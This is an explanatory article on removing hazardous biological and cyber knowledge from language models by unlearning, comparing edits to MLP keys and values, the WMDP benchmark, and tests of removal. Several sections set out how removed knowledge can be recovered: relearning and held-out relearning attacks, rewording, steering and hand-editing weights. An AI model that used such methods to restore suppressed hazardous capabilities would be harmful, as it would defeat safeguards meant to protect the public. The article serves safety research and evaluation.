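# Editing retrieval keys versus stored values when removing hazardous knowledge from language models

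## How a language model recalls a fact and how its removal is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots, much of the interest is in removing knowledge that would help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. A model acquires this knowledge during pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of text. It acquires ordinary microbiology and network administration from the same text. To remove the hazardous knowledge, a developer can change either the weights (the numbers adjusted during training) that recognise what an input is about or the weights that then supply the content. Whether the choice matters depends on how a model recalls a fact and how the fact's removal is tested.

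Developers usually train a model to refuse hazardous requests, but refusal leaves the knowledge in place, and users keep finding prompts that get round it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also monitor and filter the traffic. It can't do this with open weights, which anyone can download, and it can't recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it, that is, train it a little further on texts of their own choosing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) call users' freedom to modify an open-weight model in any way they like the defining challenge for its safety. Their remedy is to filter the pretraining data, which means training a new model from the start. Unlearning is for developers who want to repair a model they already have.

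### Keys, coefficients and values

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of a thousand numbers or more. This vector is the beginning of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and no other part of the model moves anything between positions. The MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"; many papers write "feed-forward layer") processes one position at a time. Leaving out some details of scaling, the stream at a given position after layer ℓ is

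$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + A^{\ell} + M^{\ell}$$

where A is what attention adds and M is what the MLP layer adds. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and for some years researchers paid them much less attention than they paid to attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way of reading them that most later work on unlearning takes over. Written for one position, and without bias terms, the layer computes

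$$M = f(W_K x)\,W_V = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here x is the vector that the layer reads from the stream. Each row of the first matrix, W_K, is a key: the input weights of one neuron, written k_i. The layer multiplies the key with x and passes the result through a simple function f, which in the classic case sets negative numbers to zero. The outcome is the coefficient m_i, a single number for how strongly the neuron is active on this input. The matching row of the second matrix, W_V, is the neuron's value v_i, the vector that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its coefficient. If a layer had three neurons, and some input gave them coefficients of 0.2, 0 and 1.5, the layer would add 0.2 of the first value, nothing of the second and one and a half times the third. (Attention has "keys" and "values" too, in another sense; here the words refer to MLP neurons.)

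The arithmetic holds for any MLP layer of this form, but it is an empirical claim that keys detect something meaningful and values hold something like content. Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, sampled ten keys from each layer, and collected the 25 text beginnings that produced the highest coefficients for each key. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key, with an average of 3.6. One key in the first layer responded to texts ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a shared last word, while those in the upper layers mostly responded to topics.

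The evidence for the values is weaker. The same team converted each value into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and measured how often the top token was the actual next word in the text that most strongly activated the matching key. In the upper layers, this happened up to 3.5% of the time. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004%, so the link is real, but it holds for only a small minority of neurons and was close to absent in the lower layers. That may only mean that the lower layers represent information in a different form from the one used at the output.

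Many neurons, usually in several layers, contribute to recalling a fact, so "the value that stores a fact" is shorthand for their combined contribution. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the top token of the layer's summed output was not the top token of any single value in it.

Most recent open models use a gated MLP, which has three matrices where the formula has two. The gate projection and the up projection both read from the stream, and the down projection writes back to it. For neuron i, with gate weights g_i and up weights u_i, the common SwiGLU variant computes

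$$m_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The result is still one number per neuron, which multiplies one row of the output matrix (*Same Task, Different Circuits*, 2025), so the output is still the sum of m_i v_i. Hong, Zou and colleagues therefore treat the first two matrices of a Llama model together as its keys in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024). *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) similarly groups a neuron's two vectors from these matrices as its "reading weights". Llama and OLMo models use SwiGLU, and Gemma models use a close relative.

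Two practical differences follow from the formula. A gated coefficient can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its value from the residual stream. An edit can also silence a gated neuron through either of its two input vectors, because the coefficient is a product and is zero when either factor is zero.

### One fact, from lookup to extraction

A competent model completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the person, because many people share each name. The model has to combine the two tokens, find what it has stored about that person, and output his sport rather than another fact, such as his birthplace.

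In 2023 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind traced this process in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model got right. In the first two layers, attention brings the first name to the position of the last name token, such as "Jordan". Five MLP layers, numbers 2 to 6 counting from zero, then turn the combined name into a description of the person. After these layers, a linear classifier applied to the residual stream at that position names the sport correctly about 90% of the time. The layers that add facts about a subject to the residual stream are called the lookup stage.

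Much later in the model, a few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) attend from the end of the prompt to "Jordan" and carry the sport forward into the answer. One head in layer 16 accounts for a large share of this transfer. The extraction stage consists of the later components that select the requested fact and turn it into an answer.

The team tested this account by replacing parts of the model with simpler substitutes. When they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from that one head's weights, accuracy on the three sports fell from 100% to 98%. When they also replaced the output of attention from layer 2 onwards with its average, accuracy was as high as 94% if they kept enough MLP layers, and 85% if they stopped at layer 6. They could also read the sport from an early layer, with only a small loss in accuracy, when they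 gave the model a name without a question, so the model looks up the sport when it processes the name.

That study is deliberately narrow and uses only athletes the model already handled well. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) had found a similar process using about 1,200 assorted facts in each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. In their running example, the prompt is "Beats Music is owned by" and the answer is "Apple". They describe three steps: early MLP layers enrich the last token of the subject with many associated attributes, the relation ("is owned by") passes to the end of the prompt, and attention there uses the relation to extract one attribute.

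To check the first step, the researchers switched off ten consecutive MLP layers at the subject's position. Switching off early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related words readable from the stream by about 88%, while switching off early attention layers cut it by less than 30%. To check the last step, they compared the answer's rank among the vocabulary tokens before and after extraction. The correct answer ranked around thousandth on average in the enriched stream at the subject, and first in the output of the extracting attention layer. The lookup stage therefore leaves the answer in the stream among much other information, and the extraction stage selects it. A model can also hold a fact in its stream and still fail to give the answer if extraction is damaged.

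The two-stage account is a good first approximation, but several findings complicate it for anyone planning an edit. In GPT-2, Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that attention extracted the answer in 68% of queries and MLP layers did so in 31%. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer (39% in GPT-J), some attention head also encoded the link between subject and attribute in its own weights, so an edit confined to MLP layers could leave a second copy behind. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that recall in general consists of several independent mechanisms whose contributions to the right answer add together. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), who build MLP layers to hold chosen facts in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, say it is still unclear how trained models store theirs.

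### Suppression and erasure

An unlearning method usually works from two collections of data. The forget set holds the material whose knowledge should go, and the retain set holds material on which the model should stay unchanged. A common recipe, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the forget set worse and the retain set as well as before, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$$

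where each L on the right measures prediction error and α sets how much weight the retain set gets. Nothing in this objective specifies which weights should change, or how. It rewards a change in output, and a model can change its output in more than one way.

The key-value formula shows why that is a problem. A neuron contributes m_i v_i to the stream, so training can remove the contribution either by driving the coefficient m_i to zero on the relevant inputs or by wiping out the value v_i. The two resulting models behave identically on those inputs. In the first, though, the knowledge is only suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but not expressed, and anything that raises the coefficient again will bring it back. Erasure means that the knowledge is no longer in the weights.

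Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give erasure an exact definition. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948. Suppose history had gone differently and the year were 1949. A model trained in that world would have slightly different weights. If unlearning has truly erased the fact, then the weights afterwards should give no clue as to which of the two worlds the model came from. In symbols, with θ for the trained weights, U for the unlearning process and Y for the correct answer,

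$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells about another. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. It is also a standard that nobody can check directly, since that would take many models trained in many counterfactual worlds. In practice researchers attack the unlearned model and see what comes out.

### What a WMDP score measures

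The standard test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues built with academics and technical consultants and described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The published version has 3,668 questions, down from 4,157 in an early version, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues tried unlearning only on the first two, because they doubted that the benefit in chemistry would justify the loss of general ability.

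The WMDP benchmark uses proxy questions because a public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. The questions ask about precursors, neighbours or components of dangerous knowledge, and domain experts removed anything they judged sensitive. The benchmark divides knowledge into three levels: general biology and computer security, which a model should keep; specialist topics, such as expert-level virology; and weapons knowledge, which should never be available. WMDP tests the specialist level, on the theory that a model without that knowledge cannot reach weapons knowledge. As a check, Li and colleagues set aside 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, and found that two models scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning.

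A score near 25% means that the model does no better than guessing in the format tested. Suppressing a fact and erasing it both produce this score. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. In their view, a high score does not necessarily mean that the model is dangerous, since it may know the pieces but be unable to put them together. They also acknowledge that answer accuracy cannot establish whether the knowledge is fully gone, because a model may know more than its answers reveal.

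A score well below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if it can still tell which answer is right. A model can also score above 25% without the knowledge if the wording of the options gives the answer away. To deal with such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues prepared two variants of the biology questions, a more robust multiple-choice subset and a cloze version in which the model completes a statement without seeing a list of options.

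### Three tests of removal

In a relearning attack, the tester fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. The tester needs access to the weights, which an open release provides, or at least to a fine-tuning service. In the simplest version, the tester trains the model on the removed facts and then asks about those same facts. Quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the model, but the training data contain the answers, so the model may have learned them again. Deeb and Roger point out that there is no reliable baseline for telling, from the number of training steps a fact takes to return, whether it was hidden or had been erased and retaught.

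Held-out relearning tests whether removed facts are still in a model's weights. The tester splits the facts at random into two groups, trains the model on the first and tests it only on the second. The facts must be independent, so that learning one doesn't help the model guess another. Any recovery in the second group must then come from what was already in the weights rather than from the new training. If the unlearning method suppressed both groups in the same way, undoing the suppression for one should tend to undo it for the other. Deeb and Roger built several datasets for this test, including the years of major twentieth-century events, invented people with random birth years, and a version of WMDP without questions that overlapped or tested skills more than facts. In each they trained on 628 questions and tested on 157.

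On 157 four-option questions, a pure guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so a small recovery is weak evidence that knowledge has returned. Deeb and Roger also summarise results as a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This ratio does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one scores 25%, the recovery rate is 42%, even though the unlearned model does no better than guessing. Although a successful attack proves that the knowledge was there, an attack may fail only because it was too weak.

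In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) add a variant of this test in which they fine-tune the model on data unrelated to the removed knowledge. If the model then recalls the removed facts, it cannot have learned them from the fine-tuning.

**Rewording.** The second test changes the question without changing the weights. Doshi and Cooper Stickland rephrase benchmark questions in simple ways or add five worked examples before them, while other testers change the answer format or the language. These tests require only the ability to prompt the model. Rewording is a natural test for any edit that works through recognition, because keys respond to patterns in the input and a new phrasing may activate keys that the edit didn't change.

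**Collateral damage** is the loss of knowledge or ability that the developer meant to keep. Li and colleagues measure it with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, and with MT-Bench, which grades conversation. Most MMLU subjects have nothing to do with viruses or software exploits, so the overall average can hide damage to closely related subjects. The scores for those subjects are more informative, namely college biology and virology for viruses, and college computer science and computer security for software exploits.

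The first two tests mean little without a test of retention, because a model that answers every question with noise will also withstand rewording. Nearly every method has a setting that trades forgetting against retention, so comparing two methods at arbitrary settings may show only which one was set to forget more. Deeb and Roger therefore tune each method until the model loses at most 5% of its original accuracy on the retain set, then compare forgetting. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, make a similar comparison at the point where a model keeps 95% of its original general ability. They also measure the whole curve of forgetting against retention, since one method may look better early in training and worse later.

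## What separates a key edit from a value edit

A key edit removes a neuron's contribution m_i v_i by driving the coefficient m_i to zero, and a value edit removes it by erasing or overwriting the value v_i. Papers on unlearning and model editing use roughly these terms for three different distinctions: between two sets of weights, between two groups of layers, and between weights and activations. The same edit can be a key edit under one distinction and a value edit under another, so two papers that both report results for "keys" may describe quite different edits.

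### Weights, layers and coefficients

In *Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-forward Layers*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024) define a key edit as one that trains an MLP layer's input weights and a value edit as one that trains its output weights. For example, to make a model complete "Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Seattle" instead of "Paris", they can train the output weights until the active value promotes Seattle, or train the input weights until the prompt activates values that already promote it. On single edits to GPT-J, both methods always produced the new answer. They differed in specificity, a score for how well the model keeps its answers to unrelated prompts, with key edits scoring 29 out of 100 and value edits 6. On the smaller GPT-2 XL, value edits scored slightly higher, 68 to 66. Qiu and colleagues replaced facts rather than removing them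 and ran no relearning attacks, so their results don't show whether removed knowledge comes back.

The model-editing literature also uses "key" in another sense. *MuEdit* (2026) and *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) both call the whole vector of activations between the layer's two matrices the key, and the layer's output the value. Their key is the list of coefficients the layer computes for one input, not a weight. Both papers edit the output matrix, so when a paper in this tradition attaches a new value to a key, it is making a value edit in the sense used here.

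The distinction between keys and values is separate from the distinction between the lookup stage, which adds facts to the residual stream, and the extraction stage, which turns one of them into an answer. Every lookup layer has both keys and values, and fine-tuning the whole layer may change both, so an edit there is not necessarily a value edit. Training could stop the layer from adding a fact by silencing the relevant neurons while leaving their values unchanged. Experiments that compare edits at the two stages show which step of recall to break, but not whether the content is still in the weights.

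The third distinction is between a change in coefficients and a change in weights. A coefficient m_i = f(k_i · x) depends on the key, which is a weight, and on x, which is the product of everything earlier in the model. Suppose that an edit changes the value of neuron j in an early layer by Δv_j. The stream then changes by m_j Δv_j at that position. Leaving out scaling and the layers in between, the number that a later neuron i feeds into f changes by

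$$m_j\,(k_i \cdot \Delta v_j)$$

A value edit in an early layer changes the input to later layers, and so changes their coefficients even though their keys stay the same. Changes to attention or to the token embeddings (the vectors that each token starts with) can have the same effect. So although a key edit usually changes input weights, it can instead change the input that the keys receive.

Hong and colleagues restored parts of an original model in its unlearned version to see which parts were responsible for the unlearning. They restored coefficients, value weights and attention outputs separately. But restoring attention in one layer also helped restore the coefficients in later layers, so they ran a stricter test that held the other two components fixed while restoring one. Even then, a result about coefficients doesn't identify the weights that changed them.

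Behaviour can also change when the keys and values of the obvious neurons barely change. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines GPT-2 after DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another, here the less toxic one. The model produced less toxic text because many tiny parameter changes added up. Cosine similarity between old and new parameters was above 0.99 throughout the model, including for the keys and values linked to toxicity.

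### A layer with two neurons

A layer small enough to work through by hand makes the difference between the two edits concrete. It is an illustration of the arithmetic and not evidence about real models. Both neurons use ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero, and have these weights:

$$k_1=(1,0),\quad k_2=(0,1),\quad v_1=(2,0),\quad v_2=(0,2)$$

The target input, a question that asks for the fact we want to remove, is (1, 0). A rewording of that question is (0.8, 0.6), and a harmless prompt on a related subject is (0.6, 0.8). Neuron 1 supplies the content behind the target fact. The harmless prompt also uses some of that content, as a question about ordinary virology might. The table shows the layer's output with the original neuron 1 and with each of three edits to it.

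| Neuron 1 | Target | Rewording | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (1.6, 1.2) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Value set to (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1.2) | (0, 1.6) |
| Key set to (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1.2) | (0, 1.6) |
| Key set to (−0.5, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.4, 1.2) | (1.0, 1.6) |

Erasing the value and reversing the key give the same output on all three inputs, so testing the model on only these prompts cannot distinguish the two edits. They differ on other inputs, such as (−1, 0), which activates the reversed key but not the original. Both edits also remove the 1.2 that neuron 1 used to contribute on the harmless prompt.

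Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, use an edit that can reverse a key. They find a direction associated with a concept and subtract δ times each selected key's component along that direction. With the direction (1, 0), a strength of δ = 1 would turn key 1 into (0, 0), and δ = 2 would turn it into (−1, 0). They tried strengths from 1 to 10. They also make a matching edit to the output weights, because they argue that editing only the input weights would leave the value side of the concept in the model.

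The narrower key (−0.5, 1) is meant to spare the harmless prompt. It removes the target content completely and preserves 1.0 of the harmless prompt's 1.2, but a quarter of the removed content returns when the target prompt is reworded. A value edit can't make this trade, because treating inputs differently requires changing the coefficient m_1. Neuron 1 contributes m_1 v_1 to every output, so halving v_1 halves that contribution on every input, harmless or not.

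An editor who knew the rewording in advance could do better still with the key (−9/7, 12/7), which gives zero on both the target and the rewording and leaves the harmless prompt unchanged. However, this key also gives a coefficient of about 1.7 on the input (0, 1), an unrelated prompt that did not activate neuron 1 before the edit, so the unwanted content is now added there. The narrower key has the same problem to a lesser degree, with a coefficient of 1. A key edit can be more selective than a value edit, but only on the inputs the editor thought to check.

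Adding a third neuron with key (1, 0) and value (−2, 0) also produces the same outputs without changing neuron 1, because the new neuron cancels neuron 1 on every possible input. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that unlearning methods tend to create such neurons, termed "spurious unlearning neurons", which suppress the answer while the neurons that carry the knowledge stay intact. Adding such a neuron changes neither the key nor the value of the neuron that holds the fact, so it does not erase the fact.

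### Retraining on the removed fact

Fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss (the training error) rises as the weight increases. Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the layer's output M. Because M is the sum of m_i v_i, and m_i = f(k_i · x), the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = m_i\, g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_i} = (g\cdot v_i)\, f'(k_i\cdot x)\, x$$

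Here f′ is the slope of the activation function. For ReLU, it is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when the function's input is negative. Training changes a value only on inputs that activate its neuron. It changes the key only where the slope is nonzero and the value affects the error.

Suppose an attacker retrains the edited layer on the target with a step size of 0.5 and the squared error L = ½‖M − y‖², using the original output y = (2, 0) as the correct answer. Then g is M − y.

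If the editor erased the value, the layer outputs (0, 0) and g is (−2, 0). Key 1 still matches the target, so m_1 is 1 and the value's gradient is g. One step moves v_1 from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which is half the erased value. The key does not change in this step because g · v_1 is zero. In the next step the key and value both grow, and the output reaches 2.25, a little above the original.

If the editor reversed the key instead, k_1 · x is −1, so the coefficient and the slope are both zero. Each of neuron 1's gradients has one of them as a factor, so the neuron receives no update. Neuron 2 is also inactive on this input, so nothing in the layer will change however long the attacker trains on the target.

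In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), Sondej, Yang and colleagues found that input weights were the best place to intervene in their own experiments. They say the likely reason is that only those weights can switch a neuron off, and once it is off, backpropagation (the procedure that computes the gradients) can update neither its incoming nor its outgoing weights. The same effect is a known problem in ordinary training. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a study of neurons that die during training, notes that an inactive neuron gets zero or very small gradients on its incoming weights and so has difficulty recovering. In that study, a neuron counts as inactive only if it outputs zero on the entire training set, not just on one prompt.

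An editor can also combine the two edits. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to prepare open-weight models so that later fine-tuning can't teach them forbidden material. As an example, it compares two versions of a two-neuron ReLU network. In both, the output weight for the forbidden content is zero, so the outputs are identical. The first version keeps the neuron's activation at 1, and the second reduces it to δ, a number between 0 and 1. After one training step with step size η, the forbidden output grows by η in the first version and by only ηδ² in the second. One factor of δ comes from the smaller gradient and the other from the weaker activation, which multiplies the regrown weight. At δ = 0.1, the forbidden content returns a hundred times more slowly.

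On this test, the value edit looks much weaker than the key edit. It removed the old value, but the layer rebuilt it from the attacker's answer. The layer could still recognise the question, so the new answer could be linked to it.

The key edit's perfect resistance also depends on some simplifications, the first being that the attacker trains on a single prompt. Suppose the editor uses the narrower key (−0.5, 1) and the attacker trains on the rewording, where neuron 1 still has a coefficient of 0.2. That small coefficient is enough for the gradient to reach the key, and one step moves the key to (0.46, 1.72) and the value to (2.12, 0). Because the key edit had left the stored value intact, the layer now outputs about 0.98 on the target, nearly half the original amount, although the target was not in the training data.

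Other neurons can also learn the fact. With key 1 fully reversed, training on the rewording doesn't change neuron 1, but neuron 2 is active on that input. One training step changes v_2 from (0, 2) to (0.48, 2), so neuron 2 begins to supply the content neuron 1 used to supply. A real layer has thousands of neurons that could do this. Sondej and colleagues cite a finding by Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) that models quickly relearn removed concepts using neurons with similar meanings.

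Real models also rarely use an activation function that is exactly flat. The slope of SiLU is zero at only one point, near −1.28, and otherwise approaches zero only for very negative inputs, with a size of about 0.05 at −4 and 0.001 at −9. If the two-neuron layer used SiLU, one step of training on the target would move the reversed key from (−1, 0) to about (−0.82, 0), back towards recognition. It is also hard to make the inputs to a trained model's neurons negative enough. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a penalty on selected gates that stayed above −4, and the average slope on the forbidden material fell by only about 24%. Small gradients may not delay an attacker for long either, because the popular optimiser Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so it can take steps of ordinary size even where the raw gradient is tiny.

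### Retraining on other facts

For held-out relearning, where the tested facts are not in the training data, the prediction is the reverse. Imagine that unlearning has blocked a large number of facts by one shared change, for example by making the model treat everything in a subject area as unrecognised. Let a_j be the number that the neuron for fact j fed into f before the edit, and let c be an amount that the shared change subtracts for every fact:

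$$m_j = f(a_j - c)$$

The values v_j are all intact. When the attacker trains on fact j, the gradient for c is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = -\,(g_j\cdot v_j)\, f'(a_j - c)$$

where g_j is the gradient at the layer's output on that fact. As long as the output falls short of the old answer, g_j points away from v_j and the product g_j · v_j is negative. The gradient for c is then positive, and training lowers c. But c appears in the coefficient of every fact, including those that the attacker never trained on. Their coefficients rise too, and their untouched values supply the answers.

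Now suppose the editor erased the values. For a held-out fact h, the gradient for its value v_h is the sum of m_h g_j over the training facts, with m_h computed on each training input. If the facts are independent and neuron h is inactive on all those inputs, the sum is zero. If the neuron is partly active, the updates push v_h towards the answers to the training facts, which contain no information about the answer to h. That answer is in neither the weights nor the training data, so the model can only guess. This assumes complete erasure, with no second copy in an attention head or another layer.

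A value edit should protect poorly against an attacker who retrains the model on the targeted facts and well against one who retrains it on other facts. A shared key edit should do the opposite. If a developer reports only attacks that retrain on the targeted facts, a value edit, which erases knowledge, can look worse than a shared key edit, which hides it.

Research on related kinds of fine-tuning makes it plausible that training would find a shared change:

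- *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that safety training changed MLP weights along a few directions, which mainly affected unsafe inputs. Safety training aims at refusal, though, and does not try to remove knowledge.
- *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) comes closer. Its authors measured how unlearning shifted a model's internal vectors on English text, then used these differences to steer the unlearned model. This recovered part of the forgotten material in every other language they tried, and most clearly in Chinese. They chose the steering strength that recovered the most, so the result is an upper bound on what this method can extract.
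- *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) shows how quickly a hidden ability can return. In models trained on artificial grammars, it took between 100 and 1,000 training steps when the model had a closely relevant capability, even if the ability had stopped showing in its behaviour. The retraining was on the hidden task itself, so this is a result about speed and not about held-out facts.

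The prediction for key edits depends on one block being shared across facts. If an editor instead silences each fact's key separately, reactivating some keys should not reactivate the rest. Value edits can also be shared. If an editor subtracts one common direction from many values and leaves the rest of each value intact, retraining on a few facts may restore that direction for all of them. Recovery of held-out facts therefore indicates a shared, reversible change, which could be in either the keys or the values.

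The relearning attack also depends on gradient reaching c. If c is so large that a_j − c is negative for every training fact, the ReLU has zero slope on all of them, and c receives no gradient through these neurons. A large enough key edit could therefore survive held-out relearning with all its values still in the weights. But an attacker with the weights can also edit them directly. In the two-neuron layer, setting key 1 back to (1, 0) by hand restores the full output, whereas no change to the key can restore a value that was set to (0, 0).

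## Whether ordinary unlearning erases stored values or only blocks retrieval

Most unlearning methods let training determine which weights change, and Hong and colleagues tried to find out where those changes occur. They concluded that the knowledge stays in the values and that fine-tuning only alters how the model retrieves it. Their experiment supports this for the last few layers, but it is weak evidence about the earlier layers, where the model looks up facts.

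### Restoring one component at a time

They argue that unlearning does not erase the knowledge stored in a model's values. After fine-tuning on a forget set, the model stops giving the target answers. Putting the original values back into this unlearned model does not restore the answers. Putting the original coefficients back instead largely restores them, even though the values are still the ones that unlearning left behind, so those values must still hold the knowledge.

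Hong and colleagues tested two 32-layer models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. For each model they chose ten well-known concepts from the ConceptVectors benchmark, including Harry Potter and Star Wars for LLaMA and the Olympic Games and diabetes for OLMo. They took the text for unlearning from Dolma, OLMo's pretraining corpus, and RedPajama, a replica of LLaMA's, so that it resembled the models' original training data. They unlearned the concepts with DPO and with a version of gradient difference whose retain term keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original ones. They then asked the unlearned model ten questions about each concept while replacing its coefficients, value weights or attention outputs with the original model's, in five consecutive layers at a time.

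To measure recovery they compared logits, the raw scores that a model gives every token in its vocabulary before it turns them into probabilities. Let D be the mean squared difference between a model's logits and the original model's, averaged over the questions and over the next 30 tokens of each answer. The Knowledge Recovery Score is

$$\mathrm{KRS} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restored}}}{D_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

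A score of 1 means the original logits have returned, and 0 means the restoration had no effect. If restoring a component cuts the difference from 5 to 1, the score is 0.8.

| Restored component | Recovery score | Score in the stricter test, with the other components held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Values | below 0.001 in every layer | very small |
| Attention outputs | above 0.3 | about 0.08 (LLaMA) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
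| Coefficients | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs | above 0.9 | – |

The coefficients of the last two or three layers were enough to reach 0.8. Much of attention's apparent effect in the first test came through these coefficients. Hong and colleagues suspect that training changes these late coefficients because doing so changes the output faster than rewriting stored knowledge would.

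If unlearning acts on a few late layers that every answer passes through, it should also disturb answers unrelated to the target. To test this, the team ran four fine-tuning methods and compared each model's answers before and after using BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. As training went on, the scores for target questions and for 50 unrelated questions fell together. This is a warning about collateral damage, but it doesn't identify the mechanism, because BLEU also falls when a correct answer is reworded, and a value edit can also damage unrelated answers if they draw on the same values.

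### Original coefficients can bring the answer with them

The comparison between coefficients and values is uneven. A value is the same whatever the question, but the original model computed each coefficient while working on that very question with all its knowledge intact. Write m and v for the original model's coefficients and values, and m′ and v′ for the unlearned model's. The original layer outputs the sum of m_i v_i. Restoring the coefficients gives the sum of m_i v′_i, and restoring the values gives the sum of m′_i v_i, which leaves these errors:

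$$\text{coefficients restored: } \sum_i m_i\,(v'_i - v_i), \qquad \text{values restored: } \sum_i (m'_i - m_i)\,v_i$$

The first error is small if unlearning barely changed the values that matter for this question, and the second is small if it barely changed the coefficients. So when restoring the values achieves nothing, the coefficients have changed, and the values may have changed too. If unlearning had both reduced a neuron's coefficient to zero and erased its value, restoring the value would still add nothing to the residual stream. The near-zero scores do rule out the possibility that unlearning works only by erasing values in a few neighbouring layers, because restoring those layers would then have undone it.

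The better evidence about values comes from the success of copying coefficients from the original model, but it concerns only the last two or three layers. By then the original model has retrieved the fact. Suppose the question is who wrote the Harry Potter books. Late in the original model, the residual stream already points to "Rowling", which activates neurons whose values promote that name. Copying their coefficients into the unlearned model will make it produce the name as long as those late values still promote it. The link between the books and their author may have been stored in a much earlier layer, where unlearning could have erased it without affecting the result.

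In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) show that a model can pass a test of this kind without having learned the fact. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and a second copy on the same data with 5% left out. Given the correct beginning of each left-out answer, the second copy predicted the next token correctly 61% of the time, since many tokens in an answer are ordinary words. When the researchers replaced its residual stream at the final position with the first copy's, its accuracy rose to 100%. The second copy was not trained on these facts, so the transplanted vector must have supplied them.

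Kim and colleagues point out that earlier patching experiments used recipients that had already learned the fact, or didn't control for this possibility. Hong and colleagues don't control for it either. If a model never trained on text about Harry Potter also scored 0.8 after receiving the original model's late coefficients, the result would not be evidence that the unlearned model retains anything. Such a model is hard to build for a famous concept but easy to build for invented facts.

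Comparing the weights directly would avoid the problem. One could compute the first error above, the sum of m_i (v′_i − v_i), in every layer, including the lookup layers, to see how much of the old content has changed. A simple similarity score between old and new weights would not be enough, because many tiny changes can add up, as they did when DPO made GPT-2 less toxic. A better test would copy only the unlearned model's values into the original model, without transferring any activations. If the original model could still answer, the copied values would still contain the knowledge.

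*Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports a transplant of this type in models that handle images as well as text. The researchers took weights from a model fine-tuned to know certain people and put them into the base model, which didn't know them. Moving only the MLP weights produced about 80% of the effect of moving both MLP and attention weights, while moving only the attention weights produced 58%. The researchers moved whole MLP layers, so the results don't separate the effects of input and output weights, but the same method could.

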